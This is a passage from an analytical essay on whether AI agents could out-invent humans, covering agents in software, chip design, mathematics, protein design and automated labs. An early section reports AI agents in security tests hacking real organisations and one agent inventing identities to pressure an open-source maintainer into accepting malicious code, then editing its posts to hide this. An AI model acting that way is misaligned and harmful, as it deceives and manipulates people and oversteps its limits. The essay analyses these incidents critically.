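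Security specialists tend to put more of the blame on the people running the test. In July, a month before Cotra's post, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story". His *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* argues that the security basics of the past thirty years still decide the outcome. The ignored warning of 27 June supports him, as does OpenAI's decision to resume testing ten days later, which Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, called "reckless". But the agents also found flaws in commercial software that its makers did not know about, and basic precautions can limit the damage from such flaws but can't eliminate the flaws themselves. If McKerchar is right, the danger depends on how careful AI companies are.

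Others were reassured because the damage was mild. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, attributes this view to the economist Tyler Cowen and compares it to deciding that a cancer is not serious because the first symptom was a slight cough. He is right that one mild case does not limit how bad later ones could be. But doctors know how untreated cancer usually develops, and nobody has comparable experience with collectives of agents, so the analogy does little to support Cotra's estimate.

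Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) criticizes the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism. The criticism is fair for headlines, and talk of sacrifice and altruism encourages the same mistake. But Cotra's argument doesn't need these words. It needs only the claim that training produces agents that pursue a high score by any available means, and OpenAI largely agrees with this claim in its report.

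### Incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. TechSpot reports that the three incidents involved only six runs. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The agents had been told to hack and did not have to escape from anything, so the incidents are better evidence of poor judgement about what is real than of agents choosing their own project.

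The case that the AI Security Institute (AISI) made public on 4 August is more troubling. The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes 17 of the 19 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. According to the legal news service Out-Law, it had also not told them explicitly what they were forbidden to do there. These conditions help to explain why about 8 percent of AISI's runs went wrong, compared with a tiny fraction of Anthropic's.

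In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Unusual network traffic alerted the institute, which found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

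The agents in the July attack took little account of people, which was reassuring. This agent did take people into account in its plans, and it did so without the help of hundreds of other agents. It still needed a person's approval, which the maintainer refused.

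## Engineering: what agents can design and build unaided

An agent that breaks into a network can use machines other people have built, but to reach technical dominance it would also have to invent and build things its rivals couldn't match. Agents can already do some engineering with very little help, though how much depends heavily on how they find out whether a design works.

### A compiler written by 16 agents

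A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents, all copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a compiler for the programming language C. He set the goal of making it good enough to build Linux.

The agents worked for two weeks without internet access, in nearly 2,000 sessions, and used just under $20,000 of computing. They wrote 100,000 lines of code that could build Linux for three families of processor and passed 99 percent of the tests in most standard suites. No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a task by writing a small text file in a shared folder, did the task, merged its changes with the other agents' and stopped. A new session then started with only the notes that earlier ones had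 left.

Carlini left the programming to the agents but did much of the engineering himself. Most of his effort went into the tests and the feedback the agents received from them. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks that blocked such changes.

Carlini's most important contribution came when the agents got stuck compiling Linux. Until then, each agent could pick a different failing test. Linux was a single test, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini had GCC, an established compiler, build most of the files and left a random selection to the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to be in that selection, so the agents could again work on different bugs. The project might have stalled without this idea, so it's hard to call the work unaided.

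The compiler also has serious defects. It has to call GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's, even when all of GCC's optimisations are switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but mostly failed, and concluded that the project had nearly reached the model's limits.

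Agents have since gone beyond those limits. *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* (余, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 produced an operating system from an empty folder in eight days in November. An engineer set the task, and the model directed more than 1,000 subagents that wrote, tested and reviewed the code. The system starts on a laptop and has its own kernel (the core program that controls the machine), drivers, file storage, windows and installer. If 1,000 agents had run throughout, they would have put in 8,000 agent-days, against 224 for the compiler, so some of the progress may have come from using far more labor. But the model coordinated the agents itself, whereas Carlini had to step in when his agents' division of labor broke down.

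A smaller project shows that checking code can take much longer than writing it. Anthropic's Fable 5 wrote the core of a Windows-style kernel, about 5,000 lines, in 38 minutes of active work. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* reports that getting some of Microsoft's own programs to run on the kernel took another eight days of work, much of it debugging and all of it with a different model. The follow-up post, *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*, cautions that the core had passed only tests the model had written. If a model is wrong about what a kernel should do, its code and its tests can contain the same mistake.

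Human reviewers are harder to satisfy. On FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether the maintainers of open-source projects would accept a model's code, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 32.4 percent, according to 凤凰网's *全球最强模型”又刷新了，但这还是给人用的吗？* (2026). So maintainers would reject even the best model's code about half the time.

### Mathematical proofs

Carlini's agents could compare their work against GCC because other people had already solved the problem. To out-invent everyone, a system would often have to work without such a reference. The clearest evidence that AI can solve hard new problems in days comes from mathematics. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, so a system can test an argument even when nobody knows the answer.

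The best example for speed is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Those three days don't include the time people spent posing the conjecture and building the system. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had since gone through the proof and understood it.

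The Riemann hypothesis was a far more famous problem, and a person played a larger part in solving it. It concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November that he had found with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is strong evidence of what a model can do with an expert, but weaker evidence of what it could do alone, because choosing the approach may have been the hardest part.

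The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second without sleep would take more than six months, but the Lean community certified it the next day. Engineers have no comparable way to certify a new engine.

Anthropic's other well-known result of the month showed speed more than invention. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the new model took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means putting it into a form a computer can check. 凤凰网 reports that about 1,000 subagents did the work and that the same job had taken 11 days in September. The agents did not have to find the proof, which mathematicians had known since the 1990s.

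A reliable check helps so much because the system can discard failed attempts and keep one that works. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 percent, 300 attempts give a 95 percent chance of success, and the checker identifies the attempt that worked. Without a checker, the system has 300 answers, of which about three are right, and no way to tell which. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not fully independent and the real gain is smaller, but it can still be very large.

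### A processor designed in twelve hours

Engineers can test a chip design in simulation long before they have a chip, so much of chip design is also a checkable task. In March, *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) presented an agent system that the startup Verkor built to exploit this. The system took a 219-word list of requirements for a simple processor and, within twelve hours, produced several versions of the complete layout, the geometric drawing that a factory works from.

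People set the goal and decided to stop the system after it had used a certain amount of computing. The system could start other agents to do parts of the job, so this was a small collective. It wrote the design in a hardware description language and tested each module. It then ran programs on the simulated processor and compared the results with those of Spike, a trusted simulator for the same type of processor. Where the results differed, it traced the signals back to the fault. Once the processor worked correctly, the system reworked the circuits to make them faster.

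The finished processor ran at 1.48 gigahertz in simulation, slightly below the required 1.6. Krishna and colleagues compare its performance to that of an Intel laptop chip from 2011. They also say that a leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months to develop and costs well over $400 million. Comparing the twelve hours with that timeline would be misleading, because this kind of processor is a standard textbook design and much less complex than a leading-edge chip.

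Nobody manufactured the chip. Krishna and colleagues call its layout "tape-out ready", meaning ready to send to a factory, but they made it with ASAP7, a design kit for research and teaching that imitates a modern manufacturing process without matching any real factory's. To make the chip, engineers would have to redo the layout under a real factory's rules and then test the silicon.

The human contribution was small but important. The requirements limited how many clock cycles the processor could use per instruction, and without that line the system sometimes produced a much worse design. The underlying models also made mistakes that an experienced designer wouldn't, such as concluding that fewer lines of code would make a circuit faster. For these reasons, Krishna and colleagues think experienced architects will still have to guide such systems.

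Some people in the chip industry objected that the models had probably seen similar open-source processors in training. A second version of the system largely answers this objection. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, May 2026) reports that it spent 80 hours designing an accelerator for TurboQuant, a Google method for reducing the memory that language models need. Google had announced the method only in March, and Verkor knew of no existing hardware for it. The system designed its own circuit for calculating exponentials, found an error in it and replaced the faulty part. But the inventive step was the method itself, which came from Google's researchers, and the system received their paper and a software version to check its design against.

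This design did not become a physical chip either. The system used design software to fit it to an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture, and tested the result in simulation. Verkor would have liked to test a context of about 32,000 tokens, but with few servers available, the full test covered only 64. The instructions also excluded all error handling, which most commercial products need. According to Krishna and colleagues, the main bottleneck was human review.

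### Three devices that worked the first time

Anthropic's *Testing Claude on real-world electronics design* (2026) describes three devices that Claude designed: a handheld virtual pet, a speakerphone and a hub for a voice assistant. All three prototypes ran with their circuits exactly as Claude had drawn them. About a year earlier, the company's models could not reliably lay out a circuit board.

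People asked for each device in a short request, and the model supplied the specifications, circuit diagrams, board layouts, parts list and firmware (the software that runs inside a device). Diode Computers, which designs and makes circuit boards, assembled the devices under the model's direction (EconoTimes, *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs*, 2026). The model also revised its own plans. For instance, it moved signals on the speakerphone to different pins of a chip to make room for the copper tracks.

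Three successes out of three is encouraging but weak evidence of reliability. A model that succeeded only 37 percent of the time would still get three out of three about one time in twenty. Fable 5.2 scored 69 percent on Anthropic's internal test of board layout, up from 25 percent for Fable 5, so it still gets a fair number of boards wrong. The prototypes also don't show whether the devices would last for years or pass the certification required for sale. And the boards use chips that other companies designed and manufactured.

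Ordinary customers can use the same ability. In *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2*, Svensson (2026) describes asking the model for a music synthesizer that a board manufacturer could make. After "a bit of back and forth", the model completed a design with a ready-made computer module as its core. An agent with a bank account could presumably order such a board too, since manufacturers routinely take files from strangers.

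### Counting design cycles

A design cycle consists of changing something, testing it and learning from the result. In Carlini's software project, agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, or about 62 per agent each week. If each session counts as one cycle, an agent finished one roughly every 2.7 hours. This undercounts the tests, because an agent could run many in one session.

Suppose a manufacturer takes seven days to make and deliver a circuit board, and testing it takes three more. Suppose also that a chip takes 13 weeks to manufacture and three weeks to test. These round numbers are illustrative, and real times vary a lot.

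| What the agent is designing | Time per cycle | Cycles per week |
|---|---|---|
| Software, one agent | 2.7 hours | 62 |
| Software, 16 agents | 10 minutes between completed cycles | 1,000 |
| Circuit board | 10 days | 0.7 |
| Chip | 16 weeks | 0.06 |

On these numbers, the 16 agents complete as many cycles in a week as a board designer would in 27 years. Ordering a hundred different boards at once would only partly help. It would give a hundred results in ten days, but none of the designs could use results from the others.

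Faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of a project. Suppose a human engineer needs four versions of a board, and each takes 20 days to design and 10 days to build and test. The project takes 4 × (20 + 10) = 120 days. An agent that designs ten times as fast needs 4 × (2 + 10) = 48 days, which is only 2.5 times as fast. If its first board works, it needs just 12 days. In this example, an agent gains more by needing fewer prototypes than by designing each one faster, which is why it matters that the prototypes worked without circuit fixes.

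Whether an agent can get a design right the first time depends on how well simulation matches reality. The match is very good for digital circuits, because engineers have spent decades building the simulation software. It's much poorer for a new battery chemistry or a machine that has to survive ten years of dust and vibration. An agent can get these right the first time only if somebody has already done the physical tests that its simulation relies on.

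Failures also cost much more in chip design than in software. Each of Carlini's sessions cost about $10. Krishna and colleagues put the price of one set of masks, the stencils that a factory uses to print a leading-edge chip, at more than $30 million. A company can patch software after release, but not the wiring of a finished chip. Chip designers therefore spend much of their effort on verification, and an agent would have to do the same.

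A physical project also depends on other people. A supplier can run out of a part, ask what it is for or refuse the order, much as the volunteer maintainer refused the malicious code in the AI Security Institute's incident. This is hardly an obstacle for a speakerphone, but it would be a large one for a system that needed its own advanced chips, because very few factories can make them and customers already compete for their capacity. An agent could avoid relying on some of these people by using robots, but it would have to obtain the robots first. AI research mostly happens on computers and avoids many of these delays, which is one reason to expect agents to speed it up before manufacturing.

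### From software tasks to whole projects

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* derives a model's time horizon for software tasks from a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a human expert needs. In a simple form, the chance is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 percent. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes 80 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 64-hour tasks.

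METR (2026) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, or grown about 3.6-fold a year. Recent growth has been closer to the 4.7-month doubling that the AI Security Institute found for hacking, or nearly sixfold a year. But the measure is least reliable at the horizons the best models have now reached. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest, so horizons of a day or longer are much less certain than the smooth trend suggests. METR also takes a while to measure new models and skips some entirely.

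A long horizon in software is also weak evidence of ability in other professional work. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of a professional's. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI, the company that runs the index with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

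The best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026. An earlier score of 16.1 percent covered only 218 of the projects because American export controls had interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Fable 5.1 then reached 17.9 percent, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) gives about 21 percent for the next-best models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

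Two design and drafting projects from the July test illustrate the failures. One client wanted an existing engagement ring redrawn with a different stone, as a 3D model with realistic images. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but its prongs were crude. Another client wanted a measured floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator. The 3D model it was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures, so a builder would have had trouble working from the files.

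The agents were well supported. Each had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for improvement. Humans still had to do the final judging because the automated judge passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 percent. To spot the fake bathroom, a judge had to inspect the 3D file, and agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

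The projects also don't fit the idea of a time horizon, since the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on those that took people longer, and if anything slightly better. They failed at some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing a piece of music, and finished some long ones in minutes. So a 16-hour horizon in software doesn't imply that a model can do 16 hours of an architect's work.

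With a success rate of 41.3 percent, Fable 5.2 can do a lot of useful freelance work, but larger projects need many pieces to be right at once. If a product needed three such pieces, and each succeeded or failed independently, all three would be acceptable only about 7 percent of the time. A person who checked each piece and sent back the bad ones could raise that rate considerably, but an agent working alone would have to notice the bad ones itself.

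Freelance projects are also simpler than most jobs. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Brand and Burnham argue that such tasks come with clear instructions and are largely self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession. Their employer, Epoch AI, has since tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the leading models met about 65 percent of the requirements on average.

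The following month, Epoch AI published results for six models, including Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in an agent that has nobody else to check its designs.

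## Biology: designing proteins and running experiments

An agent that misjudges its own designs can still succeed if something else reliably rejects the bad ones. In biology this usually requires a wet lab, where people or robots experiment on physical biological material, and results take days or weeks. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) gives this as the reason AI had brought big gains to biology more slowly than to mathematics or physics. General-purpose models have since taken over much of the design work in some projects, and one directed a robotic laboratory for six months.

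### Designing small proteins that bind

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines which other molecules it sticks to. A binding protein, or binder, attaches to a chosen target, usually another protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body and blocking it, activating it or delivering something to it. Designing a binder requires finding a shape that fits the target and then a sequence of amino acids that will fold into that shape.

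On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could do both by reasoning and writing code. In the main experiment, researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five human proteins and asked it for minibinders (very small binders). According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), the model first proposed how a binder might fit one target, a receptor on immune cells, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support the fit. Researchers could also steer it in ordinary language, for example by asking for a certain number of coils.

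GPT-6.2 designed the shapes without a specialised biology model, but the next steps used three such models. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that SolubleMPNN chose the amino-acid sequences, and Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 filtered the candidates. The protein company Onava then made and tested 322 of the designs. It found evidence of binding for 35 (10.9 percent), with at least one for every target.

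A laboratory can tolerate an 89 percent failure rate because it can test dozens of designs at once and often needs only one that works. If designs succeed independently at the average rate of 11 percent, testing 26 of them gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one binder.

But the hit rate varied widely between targets. One target accounted for 18 of the 35 hits, and the others had eight, five, three and one. If Onava tested about 64 designs for each target, the rates ranged from 28 percent to less than 2 percent. At the lowest rate, a laboratory would need about 190 designs for the same 95 percent chance of at least one hit. The only hit for that target could also be a measurement error.

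"Binding" also covers a wide range of strengths. Biologists measure binding strength by the dissociation constant, K, which is the concentration of binder at which half of the target molecules are occupied. At a concentration C, the occupied share is C / (C + K). At 10 nanomolar, a binder with a K of 10 nanomolar occupies half of its target, while one with a K of 1,000 nanomolar occupies about 1 percent. Both might count as hits in a sensitive test, but the second would need a far higher dose to have the same effect. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no figures for binding strength, potency or toxicity.

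RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, did better in 2023, when 19 percent of its tested designs bound across five targets. OpenAI acknowledges that its own rate is lower, but notes that hit rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers filter the designs and what they count as binding. That is true, but it also makes GPT-6.2's contribution uncertain, because good filters can raise the hit rate of a mediocre design model. A fair comparison would put shapes from both systems through the same filters and test them in the same laboratory. On a computational design test, OpenAI's newest internal model scores 43.7 percent, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion, but GPT-6.2 scores slightly below RFdiffusion.

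凤凰网 argues that the steps that decide success still depend on specialised models, and OpenAI's own figures support this. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 when predicting a protein's whole structure from its amino-acid sequence, while ESMFold2, a specialised model, averaged 0.93. A model that predicts structure this poorly would struggle to screen out its own failed designs.

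GPT-6.2 was much more successful when it started from proteins already known to bind the target. When it wrote new sequences for these binders, 85 percent of the new versions bound for one target and 62 percent for another. About two thirds of 454 redesigned antibody parts also bound. The changes were substantial, since for one target the typical new sequence differed from the original in half of its amino acids. But GPT-6.2 didn't have to find a shape that fits the target, because the existing binder already had one.

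### Claude with specialist tools

An agent that can run other people's software doesn't need to be good at every step itself. Anthropic tested this approach in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026). Claude operated publicly available design and folding models and produced binders for 14 of 15 targets, including four of the five that OpenAI used. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound.

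Two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, each had 48 hours to work on nearly all the targets at once. Their hit rates were 26.7 and 22.6 percent, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic considers typical. When Mythos Preview worked on each target in a separate 24-hour session, its rate rose to 35.1 percent. Claude could start any number of subagents, so each session may have involved a small group of agents rather than one. The 48-hour sessions could also use up to 12,500 hours of Nvidia H100 time, equivalent to about 260 chips running throughout.

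Anthropic's staff chose the targets and wrote instructions of roughly 30,000 tokens. After that they gave no scientific guidance, though they approved requests for access, fixed infrastructure problems and ordered the finished designs. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Claude chose where on each target to bind, generated the candidates and decided which ones to send. This work can take a specialist weeks, but the long instructions supplied some of the know-how.

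Forty percent of Mythos Preview's designs bound to one target from a public design competition, compared with 3.7 percent of the entrants' designs. On another target, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, the laboratories confirmed none of Claude's 90 designs. Opus 4.8 succeeded on a protein involved in inflammation, but the generally stronger Mythos Preview failed on it, and Anthropic does not know why. It is still hard, even for Anthropic, to predict which problems a model will solve.

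These results suggest that Claude is a very good protein engineer. They are weaker evidence that one system could gain a large lead over the others, because the specialist tools are public and a rival's agent can run them too.

### GPT-5 and the robotic laboratory

Both protein projects sent the model's designs to a laboratory, and the main experiment ended there. Most research needs several rounds, with the results of one experiment shaping the next. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues let GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in the second half of 2025, direct such a series. The model designed experiments for a cloud laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers control through software.

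The companies chose the goal of making cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. In this method, scientists break cells open and mix their contents with other ingredients to make a protein, without keeping cells alive. The many ingredients affect one another, so people struggle to find the best recipe by intuition. GPT-5 worked with a standard glowing protein, so a machine could measure the yield from the brightness.

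GPT-5 designed the recipes for a plastic plate with 384 tiny wells, usually 78 recipes with four copies of each. Software checked that the robots could carry out the design. The robots then mixed the ingredients, left them to react, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 wrote notes on the results and designed the next batch.

The project ran six rounds in six months, and the last three took two months. Smith and colleagues give two totals for the whole effort: 480 plates with 29,527 recipes, and over 580 plates with 36,000 recipes. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698.

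People did more than the phrase "autonomous lab" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' procedures, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. In the first round, GPT-5 wrote in its notes that identical mixtures gave very different yields. The typical spread was over 40 percent of the average on some plates. Staff reduced it to a median of 17 percent by changing how they prepared several ingredients. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested.

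The largest improvement came in the fourth round, after people had improved the cell extract and the DNA and had given GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more detailed data and the paper describing the previous record. Because they made these changes together, it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the model's own reasoning. GPT-5 deserves some credit, because it had proposed several of the paper's important ingredients before anyone showed it the paper.

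The model was also reliable within the limits the software set. Only two of the 480 plates had a basic design error. On one, it tried to overfill the wells, and on the other, a unit conversion mistake left the wells with only two sugars. But the recipe may not work well for other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best recipes on 12 others, they detected nine, and only six were plentiful enough to see with a standard laboratory method. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work still needed experienced operators.

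The chemistry took up little of the six months. The six incubations lasted 20 hours each, or five days in total. Plates sometimes had to wait for a free machine, and even in the faster second half a round took about 20 days. A laboratory that prepared its materials in advance and never had to stop for repairs could presumably have finished much sooner, so today's pace is a poor guide to the fastest possible one. However, cell-free synthesis is unusually quick because it doesn't require growing living cells during each experiment.

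### The timing of one cycle

Suppose a team wants a new binder and has to order the DNA that encodes each design. The design times below follow Anthropic's account, in which a specialist takes weeks and Claude takes a day or two. The others are illustrative round numbers.

| Step | Specialist alone | With an agent | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the candidates | 14 days | 2 days | Thinking and computing |
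| Obtain the DNA | 7 days | 7 days | Chemical synthesis and delivery |
| Make and purify the proteins | 3 days | 3 days | Growth and handling |
| Measure the binding | 2 days | 2 days | Instruments and repeat tests |
| Analyse the results | 2 days | Under an hour | Thinking and computing |
| Whole cycle | 28 days | About 14 days | |

The agent doubles the speed of the cycle, but even instant design would only shorten it to 12 days. That figure may be optimistic, since Anthropic says testing designs in a laboratory still takes weeks.

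Analysis is one step where AI can remove a queue. In a test described in the same report, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw measurements of a chemical sample. The model worked out the number of hydrogen atoms behind each signal in 23 minutes and the sample's purity in 19 minutes, and its results closely matched the laboratory's. The laboratory's finished report had arrived four days after the first measurement. A chemist spent only about two minutes of hands-on time on each spectrum, and most of the delay came from the queue of samples.

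Cell growth is much harder to speed up. Bacteria in good conditions can double about every 20 minutes, while many human cells need about a day. A thousandfold increase requires ten doublings, which take a little over three hours for the bacteria and about ten days for the human cells. Robots can start cultures at any hour and run a hundred side by side, but each culture of human cells still takes about ten days. Experiments on ageing or slow diseases in animals take months or years because those processes are also hard to speed up.

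Running many experiments at once can replace some of the rounds, though Ginkgo's project suggests this has limits. GPT-5 tried 7,502 recipes in the first round, more than in any later round except the last, but beat the record only after several rounds of results and improvements by humans.

### Can AI help a beginner do the work?

An agent without robots could try to work through people. If AI could turn anyone into a competent technician, the agent would have plenty of people who could do its lab work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether AI can do this, which was the largest public trial of its kind at the time.

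The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. One group, of 76 people, could use the internet but no AI. The other group, of 77, could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

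The trial's main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Because so few people succeeded, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, running from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

AI seemed to provide a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they did so about six days earlier. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, though the plausible range included no benefit.

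The models often gave people the wrong genetic sequences or materials, and the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone handle a dish of cells may teach things that written instructions leave out.

The models in the trial are now well over a year old. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a June 2026 model that beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four tests of biological knowledge and could also carry out protein-design workflows. Such a model would probably give beginners fewer wrong sequences, so the 2025 figures likely understate the help now available.

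It is unclear how much they understate it. Models in 2025 outperformed experts on some written biology tests, yet most of the people using them still could not finish the laboratory work. Studies done entirely on a computer cannot resolve this. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, had 57 novices answer questions or write code, but involved no laboratory work such as keeping cells alive. Another trial in a physical laboratory would be needed to find out how much of the beginners' trouble came from bad advice and how much from lack of practice.

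The trial is more relevant to amateurs misusing AI than to an agent seeking dominance. An agent with money could pay a contract laboratory, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, so it would have little reason to train a beginner. But the laboratory, like any other supplier, could refuse the order.

### Could better prediction replace the experiments?

The claim that AI could solve a major biological problem in days is already partly true if "solve" means producing a promising design. Claude designed its binders in a day or two. Finding out which ones worked took weeks, and a binder is only an early step toward a medicine. Researchers still have to learn what it does in a living body, and testing whether a treatment works for a year takes a year. Anthropic points out that some of the delay comes from regulation and slow organisations. An agent that ignored the rules could avoid those delays, but it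 would still need to find out whether its invention worked.

The best reply is that good enough predictions could make many experiments unnecessary, as some already have. Working out a protein's structure could once take a laboratory months or years, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now often predict it in minutes. If a future system could predict the behaviour of whole cells as well as AlphaFold predicts protein structures, a project that now takes a decade might take days.

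AlphaFold is also a reason for caution, because it learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had collected over about fifty years. Biologists have no data of comparable quality for most of what happens inside a cell, let alone a patient. To predict those things, an AI system would probably have to run many experiments first, or find a way to learn from much poorer data.

Higher hit rates help in the same way, but less. At a typical hit rate of 12.5 percent, a team has to test 23 designs for a 95 percent chance of at least one binder. At the 35 percent that Mythos Preview reached, seven are enough. This saves money but little time, because a laboratory can test 23 designs about as quickly as seven. As with circuit boards, the big saving in time comes from needing fewer rounds.

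To skip the last round as well, a system would have to rely on unchecked predictions, and there is little evidence so far that they are reliable enough. Claude had screened its 90 failed designs for the bacterial protein by computer before anyone made them. In the Ginkgo project, a second AI model scored GPT-5's early designs before the robots ran them, but the best recipes came from both high- and low-scoring designs. Stronger models may score designs more accurately. But when OpenAI described an earlier protein model, it warned that computer-only tests in this field are "often of limited value" because better scores may not mean more useful proteins.

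An agent could more plausibly solve a major problem in days if existing data already contain the answer. It could compare thousands of published studies over a weekend and find a connection that everyone had missed, and a laboratory might need only one experiment to confirm it. Nobody knows how many major problems are like this. A laboratory would still have to make any new molecule, and even in the most automated of these projects, people prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines.

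## Robotics: moving from computers to physical work

An agent with good enough robots wouldn't need people to load its laboratory machines. But it would have to operate hardware it had never used before. Anthropic has tested how well Claude can do this with a robot dog.

### Project Fetch

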